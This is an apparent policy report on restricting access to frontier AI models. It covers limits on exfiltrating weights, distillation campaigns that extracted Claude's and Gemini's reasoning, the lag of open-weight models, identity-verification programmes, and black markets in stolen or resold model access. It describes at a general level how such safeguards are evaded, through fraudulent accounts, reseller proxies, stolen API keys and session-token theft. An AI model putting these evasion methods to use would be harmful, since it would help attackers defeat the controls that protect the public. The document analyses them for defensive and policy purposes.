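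Anthropic's published commitments fell around the middle of that range when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company adopted a security standard that it designed to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not the most capable state agencies or sophisticated insiders.

One measure in that standard limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the limit capped any unexplained transfer at one megabyte per second, the copy would take more than 11 days, giving security staff that long to notice.

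This limit is one of the few AI restrictions with a figure comparable to a containment's leak rate, here about 8.6% of the weights per day. Engineers can set and test this figure, and an attacker cannot get past the limit with clever wording. But the harm does not rise in proportion to the leak, because half the weights are nearly useless to a thief, while theft of the full set is a complete loss. The limit also fails if an attacker takes control of the equipment that enforces it.

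There is little public evidence on attempts to steal model weights. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google saw none of the hacking groups it follows, many of them backed by governments, attack a frontier model directly during 2025. That is mildly reassuring, although Google's count would not include undetected attacks. Google's analysts also note that a thief may no longer need to break in, because ordinary API access is enough to copy some of a model's abilities.

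### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The distiller sends a large number of tasks to the stronger model and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. The stronger model can also score the weaker model's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic and Google forbid outsiders from distilling theirs without permission.

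In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
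| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and the coordination of tools |

Some of the prompts were written to extract Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which gives a weaker model much more to learn from than the response alone. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

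Google described a similar campaign in the same month. Someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, some of which told it to reason in the user's language. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and its analysts believe the sender wanted the full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

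Capping each user's queries, as Shevlane suggested, would not have stopped the campaigns against Claude. They used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in ordinary work. It is also hard to detect a campaign from a single prompt. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

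Detection therefore requires comparing activity across accounts. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and exchanges technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. Blocking is harder, because the resellers who supply the distillers replace each banned account. Google also uses defences that make its answers less useful for training a copy, but a customer it wrongly suspects might get worse answers without knowing why.

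The campaigns grew after February. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a later Anthropic disclosure, one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total. Some distillers secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. These requests are hard to detect because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes.

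By October, Anthropic had early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times what DeepSeek collected. These percentages measure the data taken, not the ability a distiller can build from it.

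Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the issue. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero, and describes Google's talk of theft as somewhat loaded. Lichtenberg (2026) treats Anthropic's accusation as part of a long dispute over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

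The American government has since backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. It advises American developers to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation, but also reports that the distillers check the quality of what they receive to detect such measures. Some of the details look careless. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models it copied. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified how much China's wider AI sector owes to distillation.

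One case suggests that a distilled copy can fall well short of the original. According to the three agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it unveiled in July. British and American government evaluators tested K3 that month for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Moonshot may not have been trying to copy cyberattack skills, so the gap may be narrower in coding or mathematics.

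### Building an equally capable model

Other developers know the general methods for training capable models and can eventually match a closed one. If they also keep their weights private, they can apply their own restrictions. But once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the restrictions on the original lose most of their effect, so the important measure is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

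Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in the period, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. It then averaged the time between the two dates over all the days.

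Epoch AI's test for whether an open model has caught up is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions were not publicly accessible.

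AISI tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. It then looked for an earlier closed model with similar results. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, one of the longer simulations, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the longer simulations because it has fewer of them.

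AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills appeared to be closing, but that may not have lasted. An October result on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the successor model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, and AISI had cautioned that its July result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump that closed models made in April.

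The newest figure is shorter but less informative. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, took 93 days to match a closed American one. The American model was evidently not among the best, because K3.1 Pro still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated for cyber tasks, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open ones can. All these measurements include whatever the open models gained from distillation, so stronger defences against distillation might lengthen the lag.

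### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and its developer gives defenders access at once. Programmers fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, and users install 80% of the fixes. Criminals then start using an open-weight model with the same skill. The longer the lag before that model appears, the fewer flaws are still open to attack on a typical computer.

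| Lag | Flaws not yet fixed | Fixed, but the user has not installed the fix | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 354 | 129 | 483 |
| 4 months | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| 7 months | 88 | 182 | 270 |

With these invented but plausible rates, a four-month lag removes 60% of the exposure. If the defenders do nothing in that time, all 1,000 flaws are still there when the open model arrives. Each extra month of lag helps less than the one before, because at least 200 flaws stay open on a typical computer however long the lag is. Raising the share of fixes that users install from 80% to 95% would cut the number of flaws still open after four months from 400 to about 290, nearly as much as three more months of lag would.

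The example probably makes the lag look more useful than it is, because fixes can also help attackers. The makers of the Firefox browser sometimes publish a fix to its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have to click once. An attacker who starts from a published fix does not have to find the flaw, so a weaker model may be good enough. Faster patching therefore helps only if users also receive the updates quickly.

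Each new closed model starts another such period, and defenders may still be fixing the flaws found with the last one. Keeping weights private delays wider access to a capability by some months, but the capability does not become less dangerous on its own in that time, as radioactive iodine does by decaying. How dangerous it is afterwards depends on what defenders have fixed. A regulator who gave a developer credit for keeping its weights private would therefore have to make the credit expire and keep measuring the lag.

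### The dispute over open weights

Many researchers and companies think that open weights do more good than harm. AISI itself lists several benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights.

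Open models are also cheap. At the advertised prices, one long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help both small security teams and criminals.

Publishing weights can make commercial sense too. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Because it published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines, and Moonshot could compete with larger American rivals. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that dominance by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI makes most of its money from models that it keeps private, so his warning reflects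 the competition as much as the danger.

Supporters of open weights also argue that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated and thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He says hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

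Papadatos has the stronger argument when a capability is new and dangerous. Hugging Face employs engineers with the skill to use an open model during an attack, but most hospitals do not. Defenders also gain more from getting a tool before attackers do than from getting it on the same day. The argument for openness is stronger for older models. Once several open models have a capability, withholding another protects almost nobody, while releasing it brings real gains in privacy, low cost and research access.

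Another objection is that structured access concentrates power in the companies that decide who may use a model. Shevlane replies that publishing weights does not distribute that power either. Each user can use the model but has no say over how anyone else uses it, and people who are already powerful may benefit most. For example, police officers gain more than other people from a plentiful supply of handcuffs, because the law permits them to make arrests. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That answers the objection only where such bodies exist, and elsewhere a company with a commercial interest still decides.

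## Verifying who the customer is

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to decide whom to serve. Ordinary customers usually need little more than an email address and a way to pay. With customer verification, the company also checks who customers are, and sometimes what work they want the model for, before granting access.

OpenAI and Anthropic use verification mainly to decide who can use a model with looser safeguards. A security engineer may need a working attack to test a patch, and a criminal can use the same attack on anyone who has not installed the patch. A classifier that reads only the request cannot tell the engineer from the criminal, so it helps to know whether the request comes from, for example, a bank's security team.

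### What a check can establish

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant shows a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. A selfie that matches the ID photo is good evidence that the ID belongs to the person in the selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number, which a reviewer can look up, and applies from an account on its own email domain if it has one.

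The documents also show which country issued the passport or registered the company, but not where the requests will come from. Without documents, a provider may not know the customer's nationality or country of registration. In June 2026, Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality.

An applicant's purpose is harder to check because it is self-reported. Anthropic asks some applicants for supporting evidence, such as a redacted report on an earlier security test. The report shows that the team has done this kind of work before, which makes it more likely that the stated purpose is honest but does not guarantee what the team will do next.

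No document can show what a customer intends to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone who plans to fix them or someone who plans to exploit them. Verification checks the person instead of the request. Someone with a career to lose is less likely to be a criminal, but an employee can still act against an employer, and an honest firm can accept a client who asks for tests on a system the client does not own.

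A check at sign-up also doesn't show who is using the account a month later. The provider identifies customers by a login or an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. The provider's systems therefore treat anyone who has the key as the customer.

Identification can still deter misuse. A verified engineer who attacks a hospital has left a name, a face and probably a log of the requests, all of which the police can use. It does much less to deter a stranger abroad who has rented the engineer's account.

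### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when its most capable model for security work was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Both measures hindered legitimate security work. Individuals could reduce this interference by passing an automated identity check, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still banned all users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

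In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity on a website, while businesses ask their OpenAI representative for team access, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also announced further tiers for customers willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Anthropic's access was narrower at the time, with about 40 organisations able to use Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

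OpenAI warned that it might limit the permissive models where it could see less of how customers used them. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will store none of their data, and others reach the models through another company's platform, so OpenAI may not know the user, the setting or the purpose. A provider that cannot see how customers use a model can rely only on the original identity check.

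By May the programme had three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ using a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When asked for a working attack on the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers defensive help. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but still declines to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI at first offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, also builds the live attack.

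The request in the last step names a website and gives no sign that the user has permission to test it. Any assurance OpenAI has that the user does have permission comes from its dealings with the customer, including its vetting and any agreed limits on the approved use. OpenAI writes that broader access will require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and customers who pass the extra verification mostly get fewer refusals.

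Since 1 June 2026, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on a login that resists phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites. Such logins typically rely on a hardware key or a passkey, which responds only to the real site, so a fake site can't collect anything reusable. Organisations can instead attest that their own login systems offer equivalent protection. OpenAI has kept making special versions for security work, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a GPT-6 Cyber among the competing models in its November benchmark results.

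### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic was already vetting some customers by hand in May 2025. It looked at whether each organisation was legitimate and complied with company policy, and how well it protected information, and then let approved users work without certain classifiers. The Cyber Verification Program turned this vetting into a standard application and has had three tiers since October 2026.

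| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
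| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers of access. For Defense Access, an organisation confirms its identity, describes its security work and attests that it has basic login protections. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs independent proof of its standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. It must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth.

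Much of this depends on the applicant's word. A firm can attest to background checks it never ran, and Anthropic would probably find out only after something went wrong. Anthropic can enforce other requirements without trusting the customer. Its developer console keeps the higher tiers inactive until the customer turns API keys off, and if a customer exceeds its number of permitted users, its whole account loses the special access until it is back under the limit. A regulator could test these settings directly, as an inspector tests a valve.

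Anthropic also restricts what approved customers can pass on. A security firm needs separate permission to use its access for clients. If it gets that permission for a managed service, its own staff must operate the model and send the client only finished work. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a customer's customers write their own prompts, because unverified people would then be using the model.

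The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced it in September 2026 as a partnership with the US government that let researchers use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional work. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1, with looser restrictions for approved users. At first only some American organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others, including some abroad. By November life scientists could apply for access to the successor to Mythos 5.1.

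Approval for either cybersecurity or biology does not carry over to the other. A penetration tester with Red Team Access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards, so wrongly approving someone gives them access to only part of what the model can do. OpenAI's biology equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower than its cyber programme and admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

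### Rules that would require verification

The law requires banks to identify their customers, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). OpenAI uses the term for its own checks. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced AI.

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on a 2021 executive order about the malicious use of cloud services and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in force. The rule was still a proposal in 2025, and its status in late 2026 is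 unclear.

Even if the rule had been made final, it might have missed much of the trade in model access, because it covered services on which customers run software they choose. A company that answers requests with its own model does not offer that kind of service. The rule's reseller provision is the more useful precedent because it would have required each authorised reseller to check its own customers, though unauthorised resellers would ignore it.

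OpenAI and Anthropic cite no legal duty to verify customers when they describe their programmes. A company that runs these checks voluntarily can also loosen them, for instance if it loses customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. A regulator that gave credit for verification would have to make the checks conditions of the licence, much as a reactor licence sets the permitted leak rate.

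### How much gets through

The clearest evidence of leakage concerns a simple restriction, the ban on use in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district who spend their days selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. They advertise openly and take payment in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. When a customer sends a request, the reseller forwards it to the American company through an account registered abroad, so the request appears to come from a customer in a permitted country.

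The ban has become a business opportunity for these resellers. Feldman argues that the American government already has the tools to pursue them. It would probably have the most success against the parts of the business outside China, such as the people who register the accounts.

Other sellers steal the access they sell. Security researchers call the theft of paid access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models. The practice came to light in May 2024. By that September, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), some thieves were selling access to people AI companies had banned and to buyers in sanctioned countries, the same groups that verification should keep out. Within two years of the first reports, the trade had a marketplace that took PayPal and cryptocurrency. Buyers there need no technical skill, according to Morin (2026) in *LLMjacking*. Sysdig,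 which published both accounts, sells cloud security, but Google has since reported much the same thing.

Google's incident-response team handled several such thefts in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises the findings, which Google published on 2 November. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and some organisations' totals reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In several cases the victim had never used the AI service. The thieves had stolen general cloud credentials and switched the service on themselves.

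Google also found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at discounts of up to 97%. The figure comes from a Financial Times report, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers replace an account at no extra charge if the AI company bans it, so a ban uses up some of the seller's stock but interrupts the buyer's access for perhaps a few minutes.

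These prices roughly indicate how effective the barrier is. When a restriction makes something scarce, smugglers can usually charge more than the official price. Stolen AI access often sells for much less, which suggests that the supply is plentiful and that being banned adds little to a criminal's costs. But this comparison uses ordinary subscriptions, which come with the standard safeguards. The price of an account with Red Team Access would be more useful, but Google's reported losses and discounts do not separate such accounts from the rest. If they sold for many times the official price, or investigators could not find one for sale, that would be good evidence that verification was working.

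Anthropic's design should make such accounts rarer. A thief who turns on Claude in a hijacked cloud account gets the ordinary safeguards, because the looser ones require an approved application and an administrator who links the account to it. The danger is that a thief will hijack an account that the customer has already linked to an approved application.

The British evidence on use is less precise. The earlier warning about hacking tools combined with open models or resold access comes from the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Security professionals originally built these tools for authorised testing. Martin writes that attackers reportedly used the most prominent one, Artex, against the European Commission in October. The tools search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, so a defender who is watching can easily detect them. The NCSC thinks ordinary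 good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

Martin does not say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold accounts, and the value of verification depends on that split. If most attackers used open models, perfect identity checks at every American company would barely have changed the total, as in the earlier example of the parallel route. But better checks could have stopped many of the attacks, or at least made them more expensive, if most attackers used resold accounts.

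The two problems also make each other worse. The NCSC warns that AI tools can take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Some of those keys will give access to AI models, which the thief can use to look for more keys.

### One account, many users

In one case that Google described, a single attacker used stolen access to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. If a typical subscriber sends 200 requests in a working day, the attacker's traffic matched that of 2,500 subscribers.

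The underground services that Google calls "LLM Mixers" work at this scale. They pool stolen keys, use them to send subscribers' requests, meter each subscriber's use and hide where the requests came from. A mixer called Jet Night charges roughly $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google's analysts think the keys behind it are stolen. The AI company receives valid requests from a valid account, and only the mixer might know the names of the people who wrote them.

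Traffic volume alone is weak evidence of whether a customer is misusing a model. A legitimate company's AI agents can send many requests a second, and the accounts behind the distillation campaigns against Claude averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each.

For this reason, the share of applicants whom a company approves by mistake is a poor measure of the leak. Suppose 10,000 people apply for verified access and reviewers wrongly approve ten of them, an error rate of 0.1%. Nine keep the access to themselves, and the tenth resells it to 2,500 other prohibited people. Not counting the reseller, 2,509 prohibited people now have access. A test that sent fake applicants to the reviewers would measure the error rate accurately but miss the 2,500 people who bought access. Inspectors of a containment building, by contrast, can measure how much air escapes without knowing which crack it escapes through.

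### Which countermeasure closes which gap

Several measures make it more likely that the person using an account is the verified customer. Each addresses a different way the customer can lose control of the account.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys and other phishing-resistant logins | Use of stolen passwords | Stolen API keys, stolen login sessions, deliberate sharing |
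| Keys that expire quickly | Use of old keys left in code or logs | Theft and use within the key's lifetime |
| Spending limits | Bulk resale and huge bills | One cheap but serious attack |
| Company-controlled devices and networks | Use of a stolen login from elsewhere | Misuse by staff, or by an intruder on a company device |
| Limits on the number of users | Unplanned spread inside an organisation | Several people behind one login |
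| Behavioural checks | Resale, sharing and sudden changes of use | Misuse that resembles the customer's normal work |

Hardware keys protect only the login itself. Once someone has logged in, the service sends the browser or program a token as proof, and a thief who gets that token does not need to log in. Google described a group that used a fake portal to trick people into handing over such tokens, so it did not need their passwords or their second login step. A hardware key also does not stop a customer from logging in honestly and then selling the connection.

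Expiry dates protect keys only if the keys expire before a thief can exploit them. Anthropic's lowest tier has allowed keys that last up to seven days, but Google saw attackers run up large bills within hours. The seven-day limit therefore protects mainly against misuse of keys that someone left in public code months ago. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier. It recommends a system that gives a program a temporary credential each time the program proves its identity. A stolen copy of that credential soon becomes useless, but an intruder who controls the program can keep requesting new ones.

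Spending limits are easy to impose and cap the victim's loss exactly, but they protect the public less. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the Zero Energy test was $168 an attempt. At that price, a limit of $500 a day would allow about three attempts a day, whereas $100,000 of stolen access would buy nearly 600. The limit would ruin a reseller's business, but three attempts a day might still be enough for a criminal with one target in mind.

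Only behavioural checks address the case of a dishonest person using a legitimate login. A provider can compare an account's requests with the work its owner described, and look for signs such as an abrupt change of language, subject or working hours. The provider has to see and keep the requests to do this, so Anthropic makes data retention a default condition of the Cyber Verification Program. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which does not yet support human review of automated warnings, Anthropic limits the programme to customers with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic has also hired outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials, which can reveal a stolen account even if its traffic looks normal.

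None of the measures in the table shows that a verified tester has permission to attack a particular system. A provider could ask the tester to place a code on the system first, as website owners do to prove ownership to search engines. That would suit planned tests of a company's own machines but would be awkward for a tester who has to imitate a real intruder and stay unnoticed.

### What verification costs the people it checks

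Customers give up privacy when they submit identity documents for verification, and again when the provider keeps a record of their work, which it does for 30 days by default with Claude Mythos models. Security teams have reason to dislike this record-keeping, because their requests may describe unfixed flaws in their own systems and would be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the records stay on computers that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work much better, but if an insider misuses the model, the first people to examine the warning may be that person's colleagues. The system was not yet generally available in the autumn, and some customers with existing exemptions could continue without data retention in the meantime.

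Independent researchers can lose access as well as privacy. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which covers confirming a flaw but not developing exploits or testing other people's systems under contract. A small firm without an accreditation or similar proof can apply for Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can show recent work. A self-taught tester who works alone does not qualify for Red Team Access, however good the evidence of their skill. OpenAI has been more open to individuals since the start. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. The first participants it named, in *Accelerating the cyber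 defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), were mostly large banks and technology or security companies.

The providers reply that most people do not need the special versions. Anthropic points out that anyone can use its public models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. OpenAI has set aside $10 million in credits for security work, with early grants going to specialist firms that protect open-source software or look for flaws. These measures help with everyday defence, but they do not help the independent researcher who has found a possible flaw and needs an exploit to convince a sceptical software company that it is real.

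Where an applicant lives or works can matter as much as skill. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or a government compels the organisation to share it. Anthropic also promises more caution towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each reason makes sense on its own, but together they can leave an honest hospital in the wrong country without the best defensive tools, while the criminals who attack it buy resold access at a discount. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, has said that attackers with stolen access pay far less for AI than defenders do.

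Verification also gives a few companies a say over who may practise part of a profession. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI says it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wants to replace case-by-case judgement with objective criteria and automated checks. That would make decisions more consistent and make it harder to favour particular customers, but OpenAI would still write the criteria. Anthropic has involved the US government in its highest tier, which adds an outside check but means applicants from other countries must satisfy a second American institution. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, with better evidence if it has any, but the published procedure offers no appeal to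 anyone outside the company.

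## Releasing the most capable versions to fewer people

In tiered deployment, a developer keeps the most dangerous version of its model for a small group of users and gives everyone else a restricted version or an older model. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how this can work and how quickly access can widen. In April 2026, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. By June, anyone could buy a restricted version of its successor.

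### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The model had found thousands of flaws unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks on many of them without human help. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to have them first.

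Anthropic chose those defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, mostly large American technology and security companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, plus the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

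On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

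A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. It gave the general public Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and gave organisations that already had Mythos Preview Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) describes the Mythos 5 group as cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and a few biology researchers, and says that Anthropic coordinated the rollout with US government agencies.

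On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Only seven days later, it judged Fable 5's safeguards good enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told reporters that the company had set the safeguards conservatively and expected some legitimate security work to be sent to the weaker model.

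The June split also changed what separated the public from the capability. In April an outsider had to get hold of a partner's access to use Mythos Preview at all. After the split, any customer could send requests to the same underlying model that the partners had, and only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept its hacking skills out of reach. (An American export order interrupted access to both versions later that month.)

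In August Anthropic began letting customers of its Claude Security product scan their code with Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, and security companies began building the model into their own tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches cannot ask the model for an attack. The list could still help a criminal who has a copy of someone else's code, and Epoch AI's Firefox result showed that a weaker model can turn some fixes into attacks.

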